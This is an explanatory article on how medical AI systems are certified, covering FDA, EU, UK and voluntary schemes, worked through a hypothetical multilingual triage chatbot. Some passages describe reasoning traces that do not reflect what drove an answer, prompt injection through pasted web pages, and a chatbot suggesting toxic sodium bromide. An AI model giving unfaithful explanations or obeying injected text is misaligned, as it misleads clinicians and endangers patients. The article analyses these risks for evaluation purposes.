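# Certifying the safety of AI reasoning in medicine, and what such certificates cannot show

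## What does it mean to certify a medical AI system's reasoning?

Certification of medical AI is the practice of vouching for a computer system that helps diagnose, treat or advise patients. A named issuer states that one version of the system has some property under certain conditions, and cites the tests or proofs that support the statement. Regulators, accreditation bodies and researchers all issue such statements, but their guarantees differ a great deal.

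Most of the systems now in question run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to respond in writing to text, and often to images or speech. Some developers train such a model on biomedical writing. Others adapt a foundation model, a general-purpose model like those behind the well-known chatbots, to medical work. *Critique of impure reason*, a review in the journal *eLife*, counts both as medical LLMs and reports their use in diagnosis, image analysis and summarising clinical notes.

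An LLM can write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers first obtained traces through chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to break a problem into parts; OpenAI's o1 and later "reasoning models" were trained specifically to produce them. A trace can look like a doctor thinking aloud and still contain wrong steps, as the review notes, and the usual tests do little to check those steps. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, normally scores the final answer, and medical benchmarks rely heavily on licensing-exam questions.

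The law regulates medical devices. The EU's definition, in the text on EUR-Lex (2017), the Union's law database, includes software if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as the diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease. The manufacturer sets the intended use (the EU term is "intended purpose") through the label, instructions and advertising. The same text defines "performance" as the ability to achieve that purpose as the manufacturer has stated it. A product can therefore perform well in the legal sense and be dangerous in a use its manufacturer never mentioned. A popular chatbot also doesn't automatically become a device because people describe their chest pain to it. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the remit of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

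### A triage assistant in three languages

In a hypothetical triage assistant, a patient types their symptoms in English, Spanish or Swahili. The assistant writes out some reasoning, then tells the patient whether they need to go to the emergency department now. A small company makes the assistant, using a foundation model it rents from a much larger company.

The assistant can advise less urgent care than the patient needs (under-triage) or more (over-triage). Under-triage may keep someone with a heart attack at home. Over-triage costs money and causes worry, and patients who have needlessly spent a night in a waiting room may ignore the advice next time. The FDA raised both errors in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance. A summary by the law firm Hall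 Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), sets out the harms of each.

The same paper sketches a grid for judging risk. One axis runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, points out that advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high on this grid, although the software only supplies words. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from Applied Clinical Trials, notes that patients are less able than clinicians to spot a mistake because they know less medicine, which is a reason for stricter controls.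 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, observes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

### The parts of a certificate

International standards define "certification" narrowly. The standards body IEC defines an attestation as a statement, following a review, that a product or process meets specified requirements, and notes that this statement gives no legal guarantee in itself. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains that certification is attestation by a third party, so strictly speaking, a company cannot certify its own product. Computer scientists use the word more loosely, for a theorem or a statistical bound that anybody can check. The looser sense is the useful one for AI, provided the reader can still find out who is vouching for what.

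Annex XII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lists the minimum contents of a device certificate, which can be summarized here as six items.

In the EU, the certificate is issued by a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated under the regulation. The notified body must sign the certificate and include its name, address and identification number.

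A certificate must also identify the product it covers. A name and model number are enough for a hip implant but not for the triage assistant, because its behaviour depends on the foundation model, the maker's hidden instructions to that model, the documents it looks up, the filters on its output and even the screen the patient types into. Hall Render lists all of these as things that can change after launch. A favourable report on the rented foundation model therefore does not cover the whole product. The FDA paper would have the maker test the final user-facing product and not the foundation model alone, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

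A certificate also states a property, which is what the issuer concludes about the system. "Safe" is too vague to check. The EU regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a checkable version would be closer to "misses fewer than one in a hundred patients who need emergency care", with a separate, stricter limit for conditions that kill within hours. It would also have to count omissions. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride, was offered sodium bromide, and weeks later was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the query, ChatGPT suggested bromide again, with no warning that it was toxic. Ruani argues that exam scores measure test-taking and would not detect this failure.

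The conditions limit where the conclusion applies. An EU certificate must list any limits on its validity, and some types must also reproduce the intended purpose from the instructions for use. For the assistant, the conditions would include the patients' ages and the three languages.

The certificate must cite the examinations and tests that support it, and the reader needs to know which system produced the figures. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) pooled the accuracy results of published studies and found an average score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose to 0.78 when only the best model from each study was included. If a maker quotes the best model's score but ships a cheaper model, the score is evidence about a different product from the one people use.

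Finally, a certificate has an expiry date. EU device certificates run for at most five years, but a UK government memorandum, *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, describes a proposed revision under which they would generally have no time limit, with periodic reviews continuing. The European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). For software that runs on a rented LLM, the expiry date probably matters less than the next model update. If the issuer modifies a certificate after such an update, Annex XII requires the new certificate to refer to the old one and identify the changes.

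### Four kinds of certificate

*Legal authorisation* is permission to sell. A regulator or notified body has reviewed the maker's evidence and decided that it meets the law's requirements for the intended use. That decision rests on an often careful judgement about benefits and risks, but a patient cannot infer the system's error rate from it.

*Voluntary accreditation* has no such legal force. A private body confirms that a product or an organisation meets a standard that the body has written or adopted. The standard often concerns how people work. IAF's examples are management standards for quality, information security and food safety. A hospital could therefore be certified for how it chooses and supervises AI tools even if the triage assistant it chose wrongly assesses one in ten Swahili speakers.

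A *statistical guarantee* puts a limit on how often the system errs. Let *p* be the true share of emergency patients whom the assistant would wrongly tell to stay at home. Nobody can observe *p*. But the maker can draw emergency cases at random, count the misses, and calculate an upper limit *U* by a method for which

Pr(*p* ≤ *U*) ≥ 0.95,

where the probability refers to the luck of the draw of test cases. In words: a maker who uses this method will state a limit that is too low at most one time in twenty. The guarantee assumes that future patients come from the same source as the test cases. It also concerns the average over all of them, so it leaves open how well the assistant does for pregnant women, say, or for the person now typing.

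A *mathematical proof* covers every input in a defined set, with no sampling and no luck. Write *f*(*x*) for the assistant's advice on message *x*. A typical theorem has the form

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*,

where "distance" might be the number of words that someone has swapped for listed synonyms. That is a strong statement about a narrow matter. It establishes that the advice stays the same, and the advice may be wrong: "no need to go" can be provably stable for a patient with a burst appendix. The set also has to have an exact description, and "any misleading message" does not have one.

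The four can support one another. For instance, a regulator may accept a statistical bound as part of the evidence for authorisation. But they are not interchangeable, and a buyer would be wrong to treat permission to sell as a measured error rate.

### Three things "safe reasoning" can mean

Suppose a man of 60 tells the assistant he has pressure in his chest and an ache in his jaw, and it tells him to go to the emergency department. This advice is right. If the assistant's advice is right often enough across patients like him, the assistant is *accurate*, which is what benchmarks test.

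Now suppose the trace explains that jaw pain points to a dental abscess, which can spread. The advice is still right, but the explanation is wrong. Calling the reasoning *sound* means claiming that the written steps are correct, and someone competent has to read them to check.

Or suppose the trace gives a textbook account of cardiac symptoms and every line is true, but the assistant sends anyone over 55 who mentions their chest to hospital and nobody younger. The steps are sound but had no effect on the answer. A woman of 35 with the same symptoms would not be sent to hospital, and no reader could have predicted that from the man's trace. The missing quality is *faithfulness*, the degree to which the trace reflects what determined the answer.

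*Critique of impure reason* makes a related distinction between a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, and reasoning behaviour, which is the logic that leads to it, and notes that most work on medical LLMs examines only the outcome. The review expresses the hope that when a model gives its reasons, clinicians will be able to resolve their disagreements with it and come to trust it. For that, the reasoning must be faithful as well as sound, because a doctor who settles a disagreement by reading a trace that played no part in the answer has not learned how the model reached it.

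With enough representative test cases, accuracy alone might be sufficient to certify the triage assistant. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism no one fully understands, because trials show that patients do better on them. But the FDA paper concedes, in a passage that Eglovitch quotes, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing to be practical. Whoever certifies the assistant must therefore extrapolate from the messages in the test to messages outside it. An examiner can do this by asking whether the assistant's visible steps would hold up for the next patient, but only if those steps really drive the answer. Otherwise, the trace makes the examiner more confident for no good reason.

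Published research gives little guidance on what it means to certify a medical AI system's reasoning. A January 2025 search by Matsuoka and colleagues found 247 quantitative studies of health care LLMs, of which 143 measured accuracy. Only 15 fell under "explainability", which included readability and clarity, and a clear reasoning trace can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Why languages and hostile inputs are the hard conditions

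Both take the assistant away from the cases on which its maker tested it, though in different ways.

When a medical AI system is used in a new language, the illnesses may stay the same while the words for them change. Swahili is a lower-resource language, one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, so the model has had less to learn from and its maker has less to test it with. Translating the English test cases would provide more tests, but they would still describe symptoms the way English speakers do, and Swahili-speaking patients have their own idioms for pain and breathlessness. The system's error rate in English is evidence about its error rate in Swahili only if someone has shown that the two are correlated.

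An adversarial input is one that a person or program has chosen to make the system fail, so the error rate on ordinary inputs doesn't show how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the assistant gets one ordinary message in a thousand wrong. A random patient will almost certainly be fine, but someone who can try thousands of messages will probably find one that fails and can then use it every time. Patients can cause a milder version of this problem without meaning to, such as when they are frightened and insist that it is only indigestion, or paste in a web page that tells people with their symptoms not to worry. According to Innolitics' summary, the FDA paper's proposed tests include emotional manipulation, prompt injection (text that hides new instructions to the model in an ordinary input) and conversations that drift slowly off course. They also cover paraphrases, dialects and accents, but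 the summary doesn't list a change of language separately.

Of the 247 studies in the review by Matsuoka and colleagues, only 17 measured robustness, a category that included simple consistency, and none measured security. Matsuoka and colleagues treat this as a gap in reporting, not as a sign that the systems do badly. The practical effect for a certifier is similar, because these studies provide few results on robustness to cite and none on security.

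### The sentence the maker would like certified

The maker of the triage assistant would like to print something like this on its website, over somebody else's signature:

> Version 1.0 of the assistant safely tells adults who write in English, Spanish or Swahili whether they need the emergency department, because it reasons soundly from their symptoms, even when a message is misleading or hostile.

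Each of the words in bold needs evidence of its own.

| Words | What the maker would have to show |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Patients are using the same model, instructions, filters and screens that the testers used |
| safely | Under-triage and over-triage both stay below limits that someone has justified, with the severity of the missed conditions taken into account |
| tells | The same message, sent twice, gets the same advice |
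| adults | The test cases include the old, the pregnant and people with several illnesses at once |
| English, Spanish or Swahili | Results for each language separately, on messages that its speakers wrote |
| whether they need | A trustworthy right answer for every test case |
| because | The written steps are what produced the advice |
| reasons soundly | Qualified people have checked the steps and found them correct |
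| even when a message is misleading or hostile | Results from testers who were trying to break the assistant, with a description of what they tried |

A good doctor will send some patients with chest pain to hospital who turn out to have nothing wrong. What the hospital finds therefore cannot be the only test of whether a patient needed to go. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering two standards for outputs with no single correct answer: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. An assistant could match the median clinician but fall well short of the panel, and its maker could truthfully publish either score.

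## Which certificates exist for clinical AI today?

Nobody who certifies medical software today would sign the triage assistant's sentence as its maker wrote it, but a regulator might still let the company sell the product. The regulator's checks before allowing sales would depend on the country and on how the company describes the product.

### The American routes

In the United States, the company applies directly to the FDA. Most of the AI devices on the agency's public list reached the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k). The applicant picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and submits a description of the new device, its intended use, software documentation, test results and proposed labelling. FDA reviewers clear the device if it has the same intended use as the predicate, if its technical differences raise no new kind of safety question, and if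 the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

FDA clearance means that a device is, in the law's term, "substantially equivalent" to another device. Under FDA rules, a company that presents clearance as official approval of its device is misbranding it.

A chatbot that questions patients in free text may have no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the company can file a De Novo request instead. The company must show that the controls common to all devices, plus special controls written for this type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and later companies can use the first product as their predicate. The first decision matters because its special controls also apply to those later products. If the special controls for triage chatbots included testing in every language the product offers, each later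 chatbot of that type would need the same testing.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to the highest risk class. The applicant must establish safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own device, usually including clinical studies, and the FDA normally inspects the manufacturing. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI does not change any of the three routes.

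The FDA normally publishes a summary after a decision, and a buyer can often find in it how many cases the company tested and where they came from. For a buyer who wants to know whether a tool works in Swahili, that summary is more useful than knowing only that the tool was cleared.

### Decision support that escapes review

Some software never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support functions out of the legal definition of a device, on four conditions:

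1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with information about a patient or with general medical information, such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The triage assistant advises patients, so it fails the third condition. Suppose the company also sells it to clinics, where a nurse types in the symptoms. There it reads only text and advises a professional, so whether it is exempt depends on whether the nurse can review the basis for its advice. The company would point to the reasoning trace on the screen. If the trace is unfaithful, no FDA reviewer will have noticed, because the company never had to submit the product. The exemption gives companies a reason to display explanations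 without requiring an outside check that they are faithful.

FDA guidance narrows the gap a little by treating urgent decisions as ones in which a professional may have no time for an independent review. That would count against software for emergency triage, even when a nurse uses it. In January 2026 the agency loosened another part of the guidance, and it now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

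### The CE mark

No central agency authorises most devices in the EU. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the company first determines its device's risk class itself. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I, where the maker declares that it conforms. A missed heart attack can kill, so a strict reader would put the triage assistant in class III, though its maker would presumably argue for a lower class.

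A company whose device is in class IIa or higher must choose and pay a notified body to assess it. The company submits its technical documentation, including the risk management file, an evaluation of the clinical data and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. The notified body also audits the company's quality management system, which covers its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. It reviews the documentation of every class III device, but for most devices in the lower classes it can review a representative sample. A company with several similar chatbots might therefore hold a certificate even though the assessors studied only one of them closely. If the assessors are satisfied, they issue the certificate, and the company signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product with the notified body's number beside it. Auditors return at least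 once a year.

The mark is a declaration that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. Its benefits must outweigh its risks, and its software must perform reliably for the intended use. The regulation sets no maximum error rate. A member state can require instructions in its own language, but this rule covers only the instructions, and a chatbot that comes with Spanish instructions may still misunderstand a patient who speaks Spanish. The public usually cannot see the evidence, because the regulation requires a published summary of safety and performance only for implants and class III devices.

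The European Commission's planned revision of these rules, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), may take a little longer than the Spanish press has reported. According to a progress report by the Council of the European Union, the Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers AI medical devices. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include any AI medical device that needs an outside assessment under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Among other duties, providers must manage risks, choose suitable training and test data, keep records and enable human oversight. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires them to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. It also lists inputs designed to make a model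 err among the attacks that their safeguards should address.

Device makers do not have to comply with any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Legislators said they did this because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were both late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the change.

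| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties, the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time that some older systems had to mark synthetic content |
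| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

In December 2026, the AI Act requires the maker of the triage assistant to make sure patients know they are dealing with an AI system, and the company that supplies the foundation model has separate duties. The Act does not yet require anyone to assess the assistant's resistance to hostile messages.

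Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the assistant could be high-risk on two grounds. Under the omnibus, such cases follow the assessment in the device law. A cautious company would still plan for the earlier date.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the act's Annex I, a list of products that the act mostly does not regulate directly. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a page by the German law firm, records that the Council and Parliament decided against this on 7 May 2026. Machinery was moved, but for devices a new paragraph instead lets the Commission limit particular duties wherever the MDR already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those duties. It may limit Article 15, although the MDR covers adversarial inputs in much less detail, and the omnibus forbids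 any limit that would lower the overall level of protection.

The European Union's omnibus also provides a generous grace period. According to its recitals, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without additional certification, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This is sensible enough for an infusion pump, but it creates an odd incentive for products built on LLMs, because a company that launches one in July 2028 can put off the new assessment for as long as it avoids significant improvements.

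It is not fully settled who will do the assessments. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, points out that one integrated procedure will cover both laws, but warns that its members may have to apply for a new designation under the AI Act. The omnibus lets existing device assessors examine high-risk AI for 18 months under certain conditions, but that period ends in late January 2028, six months before the duties for devices begin.

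### The British position

Great Britain still applies an older law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) registers devices and polices the market. Private "approved bodies" do the work of notified bodies, and the product carries a UKCA mark. Much diagnostic software falls into class I under these older rules, so a product that needs an outside assessor in Germany may not need one in England.

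Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a company with a CE mark has little reason to get a second mark for Great Britain. It will accept devices certified under the MDR until 2030, and the MHRA has proposed making this permanent. British law has no separate certificate for AI devices. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare.

### Why consumer chatbots carry no certificate

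All these routes begin with the product's intended use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) applies this to LLMs that patients use directly. A product meant to inform diagnosis or treatment probably counts as medical device software. One meant for general health information may fall outside device law, though data-protection and consumer rules still apply.

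The companies behind the popular chatbots make no medical claim, so they file no application. Anil and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of LLMs that inform patients about long-term conditions, and all of them tested some version of ChatGPT. A company can avoid the procedure by making no medical claim, while a smaller firm that rents the same model and claims it can triage patients has to complete all of it.

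Even a company that wants a certificate has trouble saying what its LLM is for. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe risk management under the MDR as "forward-walking". The company first defines the device's intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then identifies the hazards that follow from that definition and estimates how probable and how severe each harm would be. Next it adds safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitors the device on the market. Every later step depends on the initial definition, so if that is vague, the company will overestimate some risks and miss others.

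One example is an LLM that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads an X-ray and the patient's notes. The maker has specified patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms and excluded emergency care. One doctor asks for a report on suspicious signs of cancer, which is the intended use. Another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. When the model answers, the product is distinguishing between several lung diseases, a use for which the maker has no risk analysis. The doctor's wording alone changed the use, without any modification to the device.

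An ordinary image classifier can't drift like this, because it has a fixed set of outputs. Onitiu and colleagues add that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to medicine, brings trade-offs that a maker can't infer from the intended use. Some hazards, such as fabricated answers, may become clear only when many people use the product. They want makers to work back from the people who will use the system, the new hazards and the different things users could do with it to an intended use they can defend.

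A maker could respond by restricting the product, so that the triage assistant refuses every question except whether to go to the emergency department. That would help, but the restriction then becomes a safety feature that needs its own tests, and patients will ask for more than it allows. A mother who has just learned that her son can stay at home will ask how much ibuprofen to give him. If the assistant answers, it has become a dosing tool, but if it refuses, she may ask an uncertified chatbot, which will answer. Onitiu and colleagues base their argument on a hypothetical device and do not measure how often real products go beyond their intended use. Their argument does establish that a label can't confine an LLM in the way that a fixed set of outputs confines an image classifier.

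### A certified chatbot takes a neurology test

Prof. Valmed is the first LLM-based product for medical information retrieval to carry a CE mark. It answers health professionals' questions about diagnosis and treatment, in English or German, from a curated database of guidelines, studies and official documents. It holds a class IIb certificate. The manufacturer has not disclosed the underlying model, and the tests behind the certificate are not public.

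Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) therefore ran their own test of Prof. Valmed, with no financial link to the company, in *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*. They used 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines, half clinical cases and half questions of fact, across 13 topics. In June 2025 they asked the chatbot each question four times. Two raters graded the 520 answers, a third settled disagreements, and each question received its most frequent grade.

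| Grade | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 76.2% |
| Inaccurate (incomplete, or with an error that could mislead) | 14.6% |
| Wrong (including potentially dangerous) | 6.9% |
| Refused | 2.3% |

Nine questions (6.9%) fell into the "wrong" group. This group includes both dangerous answers and ones that merely missed the point, so 6.9% is not the rate of dangerous advice. For 17 questions, about one in eight, the grade varied between the four attempts, so the quality of the advice depended on when the doctor asked.

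Prof. Valmed, the certified product, was roughly as good as an ordinary chatbot with a sensible list of sources. Two earlier studies had put the same questions to 16 other models or configurations. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, mostly models that answered without looking anything up. It did significantly worse than one, a commercial reasoning model whose web search was limited to two neurology sites, by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Six others scored higher than Prof. Valmed by margins that could be due to chance.

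These figures have weaknesses. The questions and sample answers were public before the test, so they may have been in Prof. Valmed's training data, which would raise its score. American guidelines may put a European product at a slight disadvantage. All the systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have come out since. The two other published tests of Prof. Valmed found no clear advantage either. It came slightly behind two rivals on rheumatology diagnoses. It came slightly ahead on exam questions about multiple sclerosis, but the difference was not statistically significant.

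Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the mark is evidence of regulatory conformity, not of better performance. That is fair, since the MDR was never a guarantee that a buyer would get the most accurate product. From the mark, a hospital knows that an identifiable company answers for the product, that auditors visit the company, and that it has a legal duty to report serious incidents. A benchmark doesn't measure any of these. The three questions that Prof. Valmed refused to answer all concerned the diagnosis of brain death, and Kirschner and colleagues suspect a deliberate safety restriction, which the other models lacked. The restriction may be a result of the certification process, but a test that counts only correct answers would score the refusals as failures.

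Certification may also slow a product's improvement. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that it makes new models harder to adopt as they appear, and the only system that clearly beat Prof. Valmed was a reasoning model.

The study, by design, does not assess reasoning itself. Raters had instructions to mark an answer correct if its recommendation was accurate, even if the reasoning contained minor errors. The study also does not give separate results for English and German. Neither the mark nor the independent test of a marked product therefore offers much precedent for two of the maker's claims about the triage assistant.

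### What accreditors inspect

Voluntary programmes mostly examine the hospital. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and others, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They announced a voluntary certification to go with it. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

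An inspector working from that list would ask who approved the triage assistant, whether anyone had checked its performance on local patients, and where nurses can report bad answers. The inspector would not test the assistant's answers, for example by entering a description of chest pain.

Other programmes work in a similar way. URAC, another American accreditor, has separate tracks for organisations that develop health AI and those that use it. Auditors who certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, examine the company's AI management system. CHAI's "model card" template focuses more on the product, but developers fill in the system's purpose, data and test results themselves.

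Inspecting organisations is worthwhile because a hospital that logs bad answers will discover a failure in Swahili sooner than one that doesn't, whatever the regulator concluded years earlier. But the certificate applies only to the hospital, so it doesn't cover a clinic that uses the same assistant with nobody in charge of it.

### A scheme for certifying the application itself

In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose certifying the software. Conventional schemes compare a program's outputs with results fixed in advance. An LLM can give several acceptable answers to the same question, and its answer may change from one day to the next, so in their scheme the certifier lists all the behaviours compatible with a property and records which of them occur.

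A certification authority draws up a "certification model", which names the property to be certified and maps the checks for it. An accredited laboratory carries out the checks. The map's four parts cover the AI model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses to inputs, and the finished output with its effects. The map is a hypergraph, a diagram in which one arrow can join several boxes, so it can require two checks to succeed before a third begins.

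Suppose the property is that the order in which a patient lists symptoms does not affect the triage assistant's advice. The laboratory would proceed as follows.

1. It copies the map and marks every check as having no evidence yet.
2. It picks a starting check that it has not yet run.
3. It runs the check, records the evidence and lets the evidence decide where to go next. If the assistant asked the patient a question, the next check might examine that question. If it gave advice at once, the next check might reverse the symptoms and compare. The laboratory returns to step 2 until no starting checks remain.
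4. It deletes the checks that produced no evidence, along with those that depended on them.
5. It looks for at least one unbroken path from a starting check to the overall verdict, through every part of the map that the verdict requires. If there is none, the certification fails.
6. The authority signs a certificate that contains both the original map and the completed one.

Including both maps is the best idea in the scheme, because a buyer can compare them and see what was removed. In a worked example by Bena and colleagues, one check ends in an error, the laboratory deletes it, and the application still earns its certificate by another path. A buyer who reads only the word "robustness" on the label would not know about the deleted check.

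The scheme is also limited when the developer of the foundation model won't reveal how it trained the model. The laboratory then leaves that part out of the map or relies on whatever documents exist. The maker of the triage assistant rents its model, so it could probably tell the laboratory little about the training.

Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on a cloud-security application. In one experiment a model had to choose the *m* most relevant security checks from a list of *n*, and then choose again from the same list in a different order. They measured the effect of order as

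bias = 1 − (number of items chosen both times) / *m*.

If the model picks three items each time and only one appears in both answers, the bias is 2/3. Average bias for the four models ranged from 0.524 to 0.761 and was higher for longer lists. Some of that rise is arithmetic, because choosing *m* items at random from a list of *n*, twice, would give an average bias of 1 − *m*/*n*, which also grows with *n*. Even so, all four models were far from the zero that a buyer might expect of a certified product.

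The certificate's meaning would depend on the threshold, which the scheme leaves open. An authority can refuse any application whose bias exceeds some limit, or set no limit and just report the figure. In one example, the certificate records a bias of 0.640. This is honest and useful to anyone who reads the figure, but a hospital that sees only "certified for resilience to order bias" would draw the wrong conclusion. In another experiment, Bena and colleagues scored readability partly with a formula that estimates the school grade a reader needs. An explanation of chest pain could score very well on this formula and still be wrong.

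### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear and railway engineers have long used them. The National Health Service in England requires a version for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and record the safeguards. A clinical safety case report then explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

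One hazard of the triage assistant might be that it tells a Swahili speaker with a heart attack to stay at home. The maker claims that this risk is acceptably low because the assistant recognises how Swahili speakers describe chest pain, it errs towards sending people in when unsure, and a clinician reviews a sample of conversations every week. Each of these arguments needs its own evidence, such as test results on messages that Swahili-speaking patients wrote. A critic can then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that all the test messages came from Nairobi while the patients live in rural Tanzania.

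This instrument has a more obvious place for a claim about reasoning than any other described here. If the maker relies on the assistant's written steps as a safeguard, it has to say so and justify doing so. But the maker writes the argument and decides which hazards go in the log. Neither standard requires an independent body to certify the result, although a hospital can refuse to buy the assistant if it finds the report unconvincing.

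In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork. A company whose chatbot has had a million uneventful conversations could easily make the same mistakes.

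The last table compares the certificates on the three hard demands in the maker's sentence.

| Certificate | Sound and faithful reasoning | Each language offered | Misleading or hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance, De Novo or approval | No separate finding; reviewers judge the device for its intended use | Only as far as the intended use and the company's tests extend | Cybersecurity documents for connected devices; no standard test of misleading messages |
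| FDA decision-support exemption | The company's own judgement that a professional can review the basis | Nothing | Nothing |
| CE mark under the MDR | No separate finding | Instructions in the languages that member states require; no error rate for each language | IT security, and whatever misuse the maker foresaw |
| UKCA mark | No separate finding, and often only the maker's declaration | No error rate for each language | Whatever the maker's risk analysis includes |
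| AI Act assessment (devices from August 2028) | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output | Data suited to the setting; no explicit test for each language | Safeguards against inputs designed to cause errors, unless the Commission limits this duty for devices |
| Joint Commission and CHAI programme | Nothing about the model | Whether the hospital looks for bias among its own patients | The hospital's data security and incident reporting |
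| Scheme by Bena and colleagues | Any property that the authority can turn into checks; no medical trial so far | The same | The same; robustness is one of their worked examples |
| NHS clinical safety case | Whatever the maker claims and defends | Language hazards that the maker has logged | Attacks and misuse that the maker has logged |

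## Can an AI system be examined and licensed like a doctor?

None of these certificates requires an examiner to question the triage assistant the way a medical board questions a young doctor, but the FDA is now considering something similar. In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the agency describes a "competency-based" evaluation of generative AI devices, in which the maker would put the finished product through a broad set of tests and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) was the first report. The FDA was more guarded in its press release, writing that the training and evaluation of physicians had inspired the idea "at a high level".

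The paper changes no policy. According to the FDA, it does not set out even proposed expectations for the evidence in future applications, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington warns that formal policy could be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products. If that happens again, the first few companies to apply with a medical chatbot will help decide what the examination contains.

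### The case for a licence

The FDA doubts whether traditional testing is practical for chatbots because they accept so many different messages. Innolitics identifies three publications behind the agency's alternative: one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to the FDA's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies of this kind concluded that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for the present device rules. They proposed regulation modelled on a medical career, with training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

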